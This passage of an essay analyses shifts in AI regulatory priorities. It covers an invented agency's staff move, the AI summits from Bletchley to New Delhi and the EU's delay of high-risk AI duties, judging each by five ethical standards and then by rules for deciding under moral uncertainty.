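The margin is much larger on the longtermist standard. Suppose one such disaster in a thousand would end humanity, and 10¹⁵ future lives are at stake. Each year of testing then secures 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10¹⁵ lives, or a million in expectation, which far outweighs 300 violations. But if only 25 billion more people will ever be born, a figure in the middle of the low-fertility projection Thorstad cites, the gain is 25 lives. A longtermist who believes that projection has to consider how severe the violations are, like everyone else.

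The forecast about extinction also matters to people who count only the living. If one disaster in a thousand would kill all 8 billion people alive, testing prevents about 8 more expected deaths a year, and a death then has to outweigh only about 17 violations.

A critic applying the procedural standard doesn't need these numbers. The director had the authority to move her staff, but she gave no public reasons, and outsiders had no way to challenge her. The remedy is to make the decision again publicly, which might well produce the same result.

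The representation standard also counts against her. Complainants lost the agency's help without a hearing. The residents whom a disaster might kill weren't heard either, although they may have gained from the move. Developers have a fair claim to be heard about tests they will have to undergo, but that doesn't justify hearing only them.

The answer under the rights standard depends on which version is used. If violations have absolute priority, the move is wrong as long as complaints are waiting. If violations get extra weight and the disaster would be a deliberate attack, the weight applies to both sides, so the director again has to decide whether a death outweighs 30 violations. A critic who accepts only the ban on violating rights has no objection, because the agency itself has not discriminated against anyone.

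| Standard | Verdict on the move | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Right if a death outweighs 30 violations | Worse violations, or tests that lower the risk less |
| Longtermist | Right by a wide margin | A much smaller human future |
| Procedural | Wrongly decided, whatever it achieves | Public reasons and a chance to object |
| Representation | Wrongly decided, because only developers had a voice | A real hearing for complainants and residents |
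| Rights | Wrong if violations have absolute priority, possibly right if they have extra weight | How much priority violations deserve |

### Changing one fact at a time

If the legislature debates the move in public and orders it by an open vote, the procedural objection disappears. The expected-harm and longtermist verdicts stay the same, because the tests save as many lives as before. Someone who gives violations absolute priority also keeps her verdict, since in her view a majority can't vote away a remedy. The representation verdict improves for complainants who can vote, but not for a foreign student whose visa application the software rejected.

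Suppose there is no vote, but the director invites complainants to the consultation, pays them for their time and shows them the developers' papers. If they had a real chance of changing her mind, most of the representation objection no longer applies, though the rest of the public is still unrepresented. The procedural objection weakens less, because she has still published nothing. The complainants' evidence could also change the expected-harm verdict. If they convince her that the average violation takes away a year and a half of healthy life, rather than the half year she had estimated from her files, the move gives up 450 healthy years to gain 400.

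In another version, the director signed the order a week before she met the developers. The lobbying had no effect, so the move isn't capture by any standard. It may still be a mistake, since the complainants are just as badly off. Someone who gives them absolute priority will object just as strongly, but now to the director alone.

In the final case, the shift is reversed. The 30 staff start out testing models, and developers who dislike the delays to their products persuade the director, again behind closed doors, to move the staff to discrimination complaints. The longtermist now objects, as does anyone who thinks a death outweighs 30 violations, while someone who gives violations absolute priority approves of the result. The procedural and representation verdicts don't change, although under the representation standard, residents at risk from a disaster now have the stronger complaint.

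Critics who allege capture can test their objection by asking whether they would still object to the closed consultation if it had moved staff in the opposite direction. If they would, their complaint is about how the agency decides. If they wouldn't, they also have a view about where the staff should work, and they should argue for it.

### What the developers wanted and what they caused

To establish capture, an investigator has to show that the result is bad by some standard, that the developers meant to bring it about, and that their lobbying worked. She can look into the last two without deciding which standard is right.

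If a developer wrote in an email that it hoped misuse tests would keep investigators away from its tenant-screening software, that would be good evidence of intent. An email in which its engineers said their own model frightened them would be evidence against that intent. A developer that wrote either email might have made the same speech at the consultation, and a single developer might have written both emails.

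Someone judging whether a shift was capture can't infer the motive from who benefited. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". They compare the usual evidence for capture to a bitter argument between a father and son days before the father's murder. The argument would be good reason to question the son, but not to convict him.

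Suppose the director had planned to move 20 staff and moved 30 because of the lobbying. The developers then caused only the last third of the shift, and the investigator should judge that third separately. The first 20 staff might prevent 9 of the 10 expected deaths. If the average violation takes away half a healthy year, the whole move gains 400 healthy years and loses 150, but moving the last ten staff gains 40 and loses 50. On the expected-harm standard, the director's own plan was right and the developers' addition was a mistake. The move as a whole can therefore be a correction while the part the developers caused is capture.

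Even if the shift were proven to be capture, the agency might still be worth keeping. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency, and weak if regulation still does more good than harm. The agency's other 70 staff go on working as before, so this would probably be weak capture. A critic who thought the 30 testers were wasting their time should ask for them to be returned to their previous work.

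### Conduct that all five standards condemn

Suppose a developer hides a test in which its model gave working instructions for making a pathogen. The director can't estimate how much harm her staff would prevent, so she can't apply either the expected-harm or the longtermist standard. The public can't assess her reasons. Complainants and residents may take part in the decision, but they will argue from false information. If the hidden test concerned discrimination, the victims might never learn that they had a claim.

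Concealed payments are no easier to defend. An official who sells one decision may sell the next to a company that wants something harmful. The payment gives the company influence that others can't see or answer, and it could buy off an inquiry into a rights violation. Retaliation against people who report such conduct belongs in the same category. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary of the work by Birhane's team, lists retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers among the industry's methods.

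A possible exception is when a developer exaggerates a danger and so leads an agency to move staff to work that saves more lives. Someone who judges each act only by its results might have to approve of that lie. Most people who care about results would still condemn the practice, because an agency that rewards exaggeration will soon be unable to tell which dangers are real.

The standards conflict over other kinds of influence. A private meeting in which an engineer explains a real weakness in the agency's tests may reduce expected harm but fail the publicity standard, and so may hiring a company's former employee who knows how its models work. If the director took a bribe, that was wrong by every standard, and her successor can cancel the order without knowing where the 30 staff should go. The standards still differ on that question.

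### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Two real shifts are harder to judge, because nobody has counted the deaths and violations. The first shift took place over a series of international AI summits, beginning with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but it focused on the danger of those models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks.

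France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

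Several groups wanted the change, for different reasons. In an open letter before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's trade union federation, complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. France wanted investment, and India wanted developing countries to share in the technology. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. AI companies stood to gain from less talk of AI's dangers, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because it gave them too little attention.

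The outcome is hard to evaluate because the summits' declarations bind nobody and a summit's title affects attention more than staff or money. Safety work also continued outside the main programme. The international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley appeared in January 2025, and a second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious security risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, was therefore narrowing its institute's work while the summits broadened theirs, so the summits' titles were a poor guide to how its priorities were changing.

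Under the expected-harm standard, the verdict depends on how much summit promises reduce the risk of catastrophe and how many lives wider access to AI would save in places with few doctors or teachers. Both are unknown. A longtermist would probably count the shift as a loss, since governments had few other occasions to discuss catastrophic risk together, but the loss is small if the promises changed little. The summits look almost the same under the procedural standard, because the host government chose the theme of each one, and no voters outside that country had authorised it to set the world's priorities.

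New Delhi does better under the representation standard. Far more of the world's people live in countries like India than in countries like Britain, and Bletchley had largely passed over access to AI. But governments still did most of the speaking. Neither summit does well under the rights standard. Bletchley's organisers gave little time to people whom faulty software had already harmed, and New Delhi's programme about spreading AI's benefits doesn't give them a remedy either.

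People have alleged capture at both the first AI summit and the later ones. Some say companies steered Bletchley towards distant dangers so that governments would leave their current products alone. Others say companies and a friendly US government pushed safety aside at the later summits so that nobody would slow the companies down. Both accounts could be true, since companies differ and change their minds. Supporting either one would require evidence that a host would have chosen another theme without the pressure, and France and India had strong reasons of their own. Birhane's team counted lobbying in news reports but did not measure causes, so their count doesn't provide that evidence. Neither charge meets the tests on what is publicly known.

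### The EU's digital omnibus

The second shift changed the law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, identify people by their faces or serve as safety components in machines. Providers have to manage risks, check for bias and keep records. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products.

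In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. An official said that "simplification is not deregulation", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, records the final vote in June 2026 as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council, in which national governments vote, approved the amendments later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

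*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the requirements for hiring software and similar systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay can outlast those dates, because a type of system already on the market before its deadline may stay on sale without meeting the requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years.

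The law did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models already have to assess the risks of weapons and loss of control, while a company that sells hiring software doesn't face the high-risk duties until December 2027. Like the invented agency's move, the omnibus shifted priority away from discrimination and, in relative terms, towards catastrophic risk, although its supporters justified it by the cost and difficulty of compliance.

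#### Who pressed for the delay?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's demands. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, wanted to delay the Act until at least 12 months after guidance or standards became available. DigitalEurope, another trade association, asked for at least 12 months after standards were published, and Meta asked for a pause in implementation and enforcement. The digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in the EU had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The Trump administration also backed a delay.

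The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) finds that, of the eight main changes it examines, seven closely match the positions of big companies and their associations. Three of the eight concern the AI Act, and all three match. This is good evidence of what the companies wanted but weaker evidence that they caused the changes, because the Commission had another reason for the delay.

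Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following official technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Many national regulators weren't ready either, so some delay was likely even without the lobbying. But companies' own experts help write such standards, so an investigator would have to check whether any of them slowed the work on purpose.

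What later happened to the three changes also helps to distinguish influence from coincidence. The Commission had proposed that companies which judge their own systems not to be high-risk should no longer have to register them in a public database. The lobby group Dot Europe had asked for exactly that. The final law keeps the registration in a simplified form. Parliament and the Council accepted the wider permission Google had wanted for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but they changed "necessary" to "strictly necessary". They also set fixed dates for the delay. If the last standards appear in mid-2027, DigitalEurope's formula would have postponed the duties until at least mid-2028, about half a year later than the law does for hiring software.

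Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also quote a document that offers better evidence of intent, in which Google says of an earlier EU privacy law that "we have been successful in slowing down and delaying" the process. The document is still a company's account of its own success, and it concerns a different law. For the AI Act's delay, the two groups show public demands followed by a similar proposal.

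#### Five verdicts on the delay

On the expected-harm standard, the case for the delay depends mainly on what the duties would have achieved in 2026 without standards or regulators. Suppose, for illustration, that the duties would prevent 1,000 serious violations a year once the whole system was working. If they would have worked equally well in the meantime, a 16-month delay would allow about 1,300 violations. If they would have worked only a tenth as well, it would allow about 130, and the money that companies save on compliance could plausibly outweigh that harm. The systems that can stay on sale after the deadline would add to either figure. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a full impact assessment would have been the obvious place to estimate it.

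The delay itself matters little to a longtermist, because it doesn't change the duties for the most advanced models. The law also widens the EU AI Office's powers over systems built on such models and calls for the office to have more expert staff.

The delay has a mixed record on procedure. An elected parliament and 27 governments approved it, and the reasons are in the law, but the preparation was weaker. The Good Lobby complains that the Commission skipped public consultation and an impact assessment. The complaint about consultation goes too far, since several of the industry demands that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote were submissions to the Commission's public feedback page, where campaigners could comment too. The complaint about the impact assessment is stronger. In three other cases, including an omnibus on companies' environmental and human-rights duties, the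 European Ombudsman looked into complaints that the Commission had pleaded urgency to avoid impact assessments. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) report in *By Invitation Only* that the Ombudsman found maladministration, and that closed-door consultations on that omnibus favoured large companies. They also quote the Commission's guidelines, under which officials should consult broadly to avoid "regulatory capture". The AI omnibus may have had similar faults, but this evidence about another law doesn't prove that it did.

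Under the representation standard, job applicants and people whom AI assesses at a border are the groups most obviously missing. Companies could pay specialists to propose changes article by article, while applicants depended on digital-rights groups. Many of the people at the border can't vote in the EU.

The rights standard gives critics their strongest case. Eva Simon, writing for the campaign group Liberties, objected that the proposal would delay essential safeguards and weaken transparency. According to the amending law's own text, its changes should not reduce the protection of fundamental rights, but an applicant whom biased software rejects in 2027 has less protection than she would have had under the original Act. She can still rely on ordinary discrimination law if she finds out what happened. The amending law also strengthens other rights by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems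 that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing rights violations could welcome the bans and condemn the delay.

Raposo (2026) objects from the other side, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". By July, Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry complaining that the EU's deregulation was too slow and digital-rights groups that it went too far. Complaints from both sides don't show that the law struck the right balance, because one side may be right.

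| Standard | Summits: from safety to impact | EU: high-risk duties postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Unclear without knowing what summit promises and wider access achieve | A small loss or even a gain if the duties couldn't have worked in 2026, a larger loss if they could |
| Longtermist | Probably a loss, perhaps a small one | Little change |
| Procedural | Weak authority before and after | Valid law after thin preparation |
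| Representation | A partial correction | Weak, because the people assessed had little voice |
| Rights | Little remedy before or after | A loss for job applicants, a gain for victims of sexual images |

The capture tests apply across the standards in this table. The companies openly sought the delay, and by the rights standard it made things worse for some people. A critic who uses that standard still has to show that without the lobbying the duties would have started in 2026, or at least before December 2027. A 2026 start is doubtful because the technical standards were late. A start between then and December 2027 is plausible but not yet proven.

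### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disputes are about facts. In the agency's case, an auditor could count the violations that the 30 staff had prevented and use dated orders to find out what the director had planned before the consultation. How far the risk of disaster fell is also a question of fact, though the estimate may never be precise enough to tell one in a million from one in 3 million. In the EU's case, researchers could compare companies that adopt the new quality-management standard early with similar companies that don't, and see whether the early adopters' systems discriminate less. Minutes and drafts could show who proposed December 2027, and why. Historians of the summits could check whether the 16 companies kept the promises they made in Seoul, and whether they would have done the same without a summit.

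Other disputes would remain after all of that work. An audit can't settle whether the director should count people who don't yet exist, or whether a fair hearing matters when it leads to a worse result. Two members of the European Parliament could agree that the duties would have prevented only 130 violations before December 2027 and still vote differently, because one thinks the savings justify the delay and the other thinks a government may not postpone protection from discrimination to save companies money.

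The comparison between a death and 30 violations raises both kinds of question. Researchers can find out how long victims of discrimination spend without a home or a job, and how their health suffers. That evidence could rule out some answers. If the average victim lost two healthy years, anyone who measures harm in healthy years would have to accept that the director made a mistake. But someone who thinks that discrimination wrongs a person even when it doesn't harm her would reject that measure, and would reach the same verdict whether the average victim lost two healthy years or a week.

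## How should a person choose when unsure which standard is right?

Someone may know every fact about a shift in AI priorities and still not know whether it was right, because she can't decide how to weigh a violated right against the chance to save a life. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty* and describe it with *credences*, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1.

Suppose the director of the invented agency is unsure which standard is right and has not yet moved any staff. Thirty of her staff investigate discriminatory automated decisions, and she could move none, 15 or all 30 of them to testing AI models for catastrophic misuse. Her credence is 0.4 in the expected-harm standard, 0.25 in the longtermist standard and 0.35 in the rights standard. For each standard, she scores how strong the reasons for each option would be if that standard were correct. Philosophers call this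 strength the option's *choiceworthiness*. All the numbers here are assumptions.

| Standard | Credence | Move none | Move 15 | Move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.4 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Longtermist | 0.25 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Rights | 0.35 | 100 | 70 | 0 |

The rights scores fall slowly at first because the 15 investigators who stay can take the gravest complaints. The longtermist scores rise quickly at first because the first testers find the worst flaws. A rights score of 70 for moving 15 staff makes sense only if the rights standard gives violations extra weight rather than absolute priority.

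### The likeliest standard or the likeliest option

The simplest rule is to follow the standard she thinks is most likely to be right. For her that is expected harm, so she moves all 30. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends a rule of this kind, arguing that it gives consistent choices over time and never requires comparing one theory's scores with another's.

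The rule's answer can change with how she counts the standards. Suppose she splits her 0.4 for the expected-harm standard equally between two versions, one that counts a death next year as slightly less bad than a death today and one that doesn't. Moving 30 staff is still better under both versions. But rights, at 0.35, is now her likeliest standard, so under the rule she should move nobody, even though she has learned nothing new about the agency or its work.

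Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two versions are the same theory if the person choosing is certain they will never disagree in any situation she faces. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think this makes matters worse. They imagine Tracy, who has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, a view that gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off. The 98 versions differ only in rare cases, and all of them imply that the unequal distribution Tracy is considering is wrong. Because they sometimes differ, they count as separate theories, which makes utilitarianism the theory she finds most likely. Under the rule, she should then choose the distribution, even though she is 98% sure that doing so is wrong.

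She can avoid this by choosing the *option* most likely to be right. In the agency's case the answer is the same, because expected harm and longtermism both favour moving 30 and have a combined credence of 0.65. That figure stays the same however finely she divides the standards.

The two rules can disagree. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. The theory she finds most likely therefore supports the pie, but linguine with clams has a 50% chance of being permissible, more than any other dish. Newberry and Ord think she should have the lentil curry, because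 she would lose only a little pleasure if only humans matter, while the other dishes could be seriously wrong.

A person following either rule cannot choose the curry, because neither rule considers how much is at stake. If the director's expected-harm scores were 79, 79.5 and 80, the options would be nearly equal by that standard. Under either rule, she would still have to move all 30 staff, however grave the resulting violations.

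### Weighing every standard's verdict

The best-known rule that takes the stakes into account is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. She multiplies each standard's score for an option by her credence in that standard, and adds up the results:

*EC*(*a*) = Σ *cᵢ* × *CWᵢ*(*a*)

Here *cᵢ* is her credence in standard *i*, and *CWᵢ*(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* if that standard is correct. For moving 15 staff, the sum is 0.4 × 65 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.35 × 70, or 65.5. The sum is 55 for moving none and 57 for moving all 30, so she should move 15.

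The rule selects moving 15, even though that is not the best option under any of the three standards. If only the best option is right, the director can be certain that moving 15 is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as a strength of the rule. In one of their cases, Susan must choose between three treatments and is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of the treatments are each perfectly acceptable on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both and seems the obvious choice.

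MacAskill and colleagues also argue that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat uncertainty about facts, for which a weighted average is the standard method. Suppose Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person, and she may not know which. It would be strange if she had to find out before she could decide whether to eat chicken. The agency's director could be in the same position. She may hesitate over discrimination because she doesn't know how badly it hurts people, how much the wrong itself matters, or both.

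Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) argue in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that a person torn between moral theories should look for the best compromise, whereas a weighted average is designed to find the best gamble. In their example, a donor named Jane is choosing between deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming, and 40% in a theory on which it does five times as much good when spent on soup kitchens. She would maximize the weighted average by giving everything to deworming, but many people would split the money.

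The agency's compromise is fragile for the same reason. If the longtermist scores were 0, 50 and 100 and the rights scores 100, 50 and 0, each staff move would change a given score by the same amount. The totals would then be 55, 56 and 57, and she should move all 30. The middle option wins in the original table only because the first 15 moves raise the longtermist score more, and lower the rights score less, than the last 15. Whether this is true depends on the agency's work, and she could check by looking at which complaints the remaining investigators would have to drop.

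### Comparing the scales

The director scored longtermism from 0 to 100, but she could just as well have scored it from 0 to 1,000. If she multiplies the longtermist scores by ten, the totals become 55 for moving none, 200.5 for moving 15 and 282 for moving 30. Her credences and the longtermist ranking stay the same, but the option with the highest total changes from moving 15 to moving 30. Even doubling the scores would have changed the result.

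The numbers that represent a theory have no natural unit. On the longtermist standard, the first 15 moves achieve one and a half times as much as the last 15 (60 versus 40), and that ratio is the same on any scale. If she adds 500 to every longtermist score, each total rises by 125 and the ranking doesn't change. But if she multiplies those scores, she implies that more is at stake under longtermism than under the other standards, and she can't tell from the longtermist scores alone whether that is true.

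Sometimes two theories share a unit for measuring harm. Someone who thinks violations count ten times as much as other harms may agree with a supporter of the expected-harm standard about how bad an accidental death is. The director can then put both theories on one scale by giving that death the same score under each.

This method can fail even for closely related theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a version of prioritarianism that takes the square root of the years each person lives. Suppose a drug gives nine more years to someone who has lived 16. The gain is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16, or 1, for the prioritarian, which suggests an exchange rate of 9 to 1. If the patient has lived 64 years, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the exchange rate is more than 16 to 1. No single rate fits both ages,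 even though the two theories agree that saving two such patients is twice as good as saving one.

When theories share no unit, one remedy is to *normalise* them by rescaling their scores so that theories held with equal credence have equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range. The expected-harm scores become 0, 50 and 100, while scores on the other two standards already run from 0 to 100. The totals are then 35, 59.5 and 65, so moving all 30 staff scores highest.

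MacAskill and colleagues object that equal ranges give too much weight to theories that sort almost everything into two classes. In their example, a woman has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range over all possible choices, a lie is as bad under the first as those 10 billion lives are under the second, so she shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door even to save her family.

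They prefer to equalise the *variance*, which measures how far a theory's scores spread around their average. To do this, the director subtracts each standard's average score from its scores and divides the results by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The totals are then about −0.45 for moving none, 0.15 for moving 15 and 0.30 for moving 30, so moving 30 again scores highest.

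Both methods favour 30 because they remove a difference in range between the standards. In the original table, the expected-harm scores differ by only 30 points, and the other standards' scores differ by 100. Once normalising removes this difference, the standard in which she has the highest credence gains influence. If the 30 points meant that relatively little was at stake under the expected-harm standard, she has discarded important information. She could keep it by normalising over all the decisions she might face instead of these three options, but she would have to imagine and score far more choices.

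Some theories only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues suggest handling these with the *Borda rule*, a voting method in which an option gets a point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by the credence in the theory. Moving 30 staff gets 2 × 0.65, or 1.3 points. Moving 15 gets 1 and moving none gets 0.7. The rule doesn't need a common unit, but it treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between second and third, even though the second gap is more than twice the first under the rights standard.

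### When one standard dominates the sum

If the longtermist scores are ten times as large, they supply 250 of the 282 points for moving 30 staff, although the director thinks longtermism is probably false. She could cut her credence in longtermism to 6%, split the rest between the other two standards in the same ratio as before, and get the same answer. If the scores were a million times as large, a credence of one in a million would be enough to produce that answer. Given Bostrom's estimate of the number of future lives, a multiplier of that size is not far-fetched for someone who counts lives.

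This resembles the case of the wizard who offers an enormous reward for a wallet, except that the doubtful claim there was about what would happen. The director may be sure what her staff can achieve and still doubt the standard that makes it so valuable. Other theories besides longtermism can have this effect. Newberry and Ord mention a view on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone with a tiny credence in that view might have to arrange her whole life around it.

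MacAskill and colleagues answer that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, for instance when someone gives a small probability to an infinitely good afterlife. They say that a solution there will probably work here too. This is a fair defence of their analogy, but it doesn't help the director decide, because they also say that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

If the director normalises the standards, multiplying all the longtermist scores by ten changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. But normalising is right only if the standards have no common unit. A longtermist who agrees with everyone else about the value of one life will say that more is at stake under her standard because it counts more lives, and that giving the standards equal influence would hide this. If there is a common unit, the longtermist standard's dominance follows from the director's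 own credence in it, and she may want to check whether she has good reasons for that credence.

### An imagined parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched a different approach, which he called a kind of metaphor. The director imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Her parliament would have 40 delegates for expected harm, 25 for longtermism and 35 for rights. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

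Newberry and Ord add a voting rule. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives a majority a reason to bargain with a minority, because the minority might win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the director never has to act on an unlucky draw. Real politicians would realize that there is no lottery, but the director can stipulate that her imaginary delegates believe in it.

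If her delegates make no deal, there is a 65% chance of moving 30 staff and a 35% chance of moving none. By the scores in the first table, that lottery is worth 69.5 to the expected-harm delegates, 65 to the longtermists and 35 to the rights delegates. Moving 15 staff would be worth 65, 60 and 70 to them, respectively. The first two groups would do worse than in the lottery, so they refuse that compromise, and the parliament votes to move all 30.

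The result changes if delegates may propose moving other numbers of staff. Suppose the scores change evenly between the options in the table. Moving 21 staff then scores 71, 76 and 42, which all three groups prefer to the lottery. All three would also accept 20 or 22. The director can choose among these with John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which selects the option with the largest product of the groups' gains over the lottery. Moving 21 gives gains of 1.5, 11 and 7, whose product is 115.5. The products for 20 and 22 are about 49 and 80, so the delegates settle on 21. If the director multiplies the longtermist scores by ten, all three products grow tenfold, so the choice is still 21.

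Kaczmarek and colleagues use a market instead of a parliament. Each theory's representative gets a share of the resources equal to the director's credence in that theory and may spend it freely or make deals. Expected harm gets 12 of the 30 posts, longtermism 7.5 and rights 10.5. The first two representatives move all their posts to misuse tests, so 19.5 posts move and the rest stay. No deal could improve on this for everyone, because moving more posts would be worse by the rights scores and moving fewer would be worse by the other two. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar split for a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. She would give 60% of her donations to global health.

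Deals matter more when the representatives' choices cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is evenly split between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she divides her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, she achieves nothing by either theory's standard. Both representatives would rather buy malaria nets, so they agree on that. Some decisions can't be divided, though, since the director can assign half a post but can't sign 65% of a contract.

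| Rule | Staff moved | If longtermist scores are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest standard | 30 | 30 |
| Option most likely to be right | 30 | 30 |
| Highest expected choiceworthiness | 15 | 30 |
| The same, with equal ranges or variances | 30 | 30 |
| Borda rule | 30 | 30 |
| Parliament that may propose any number | 21 | 21 |
| Posts divided by credence | 19.5 | 19.5 |

Bargaining can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose the director has equal credence in three theories that rank options A, B and C differently. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If she takes these choices one at a time and pays a little for each change, she can end up back at her original option with less money. Gustafsson and Torpman wanted to avoid this kind of inconsistency,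 and Newberry and Ord admit that it is a major defect. She could prevent it by putting every decision of her life to the parliament at once, but nobody could work out the result.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, found bargaining somewhat less prone than expected choiceworthiness to domination by a theory that assigns vast stakes. They still tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness, though they later left the question open. Bargaining seems the more natural choice when the budget is divisible and the standards have no common unit. If the standards share a unit, though, a bargain can leave a great deal of good undone, whichever standard's estimate of the stakes is used.

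### Rights that have no price

Absolute priority for rights is hard to put into a weighted sum. One way is to assign a score of minus infinity to any move that leaves a violation without a remedy. Multiplying that score by any credence above zero still gives minus infinity, so a director with 0.1% credence in absolute priority could never move anyone while complaints were waiting, even if she were sure the tests would save a million lives.

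If she also gives some credence to a theory on which leaving people unprotected from a deadly attack is absolutely wrong, then keeping everyone on complaints scores minus infinity too, and the sum can't rank any of her options. She can't avoid this by setting her credence in absolute theories to exactly zero, because then no argument or evidence could ever change her mind about them.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating an absolute theory as one that only ranks options, so that the person choosing can use the Borda rule. This stops infinite value from outweighing every other theory, but it removes what made the theory absolute. Someone who believes that a remedy must come first will not be satisfied with giving it two points for first place. The parliament has a similar effect, because delegates for absolute priority can vote against any move but can't veto it.

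Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility*, propose evaluating sets of options instead of single options. They argue that this suits people who have some credence in theories that don't judge acts purely by their consequences. Such theories often classify acts as permitted or forbidden, and a single score can obscure that distinction.

The director should at least divide her 0.35 credence in rights among the versions of that standard. The ban on violating rights gives all three options the same score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If she puts 0.15 in the ban and 0.2 in the extra weight, the other scores add up to 40 for moving none, 55 for moving 15 and 57 for moving 30. She should now move all 30, although her total credence in rights hasn't changed.

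### Standards for how to decide

The procedural and representation standards are missing from the director's table because they mostly apply to how she decides, not to how many staff she moves. To include them, she has to describe her options more fully, for example as "move 15 today by private order" and "move 15 after a three-month public hearing".

She can treat a fair process as a constraint and remove every option that fails it before comparing the rest, or she can give it a weight alongside the other standards. Suppose her credence in the procedural standard is 0.2, and she shrinks her other three credences in proportion. Suppose also that the hearing scores 100 under the procedural standard and the private order scores 0, but the delay from the hearing lowers the other standards' combined score from 65.5 to 60.5. The hearing then scores 0.8 × 60.5 + 0.2 × 100 = 68.4 overall, well above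 the private order's 0.8 × 65.5 = 52.4.

In an emergency, such as a newly released model that is already helping people make a pathogen, the delay might mean a loss of 50 points. The hearing's total would then fall to 32.4, and the private order would score higher. The constraint would still require her to hold the hearing, which is a lot to demand for the sake of a standard she thinks is probably wrong. But the weight has a weakness too, because an official in a hurry can easily persuade herself that she faces an emergency.

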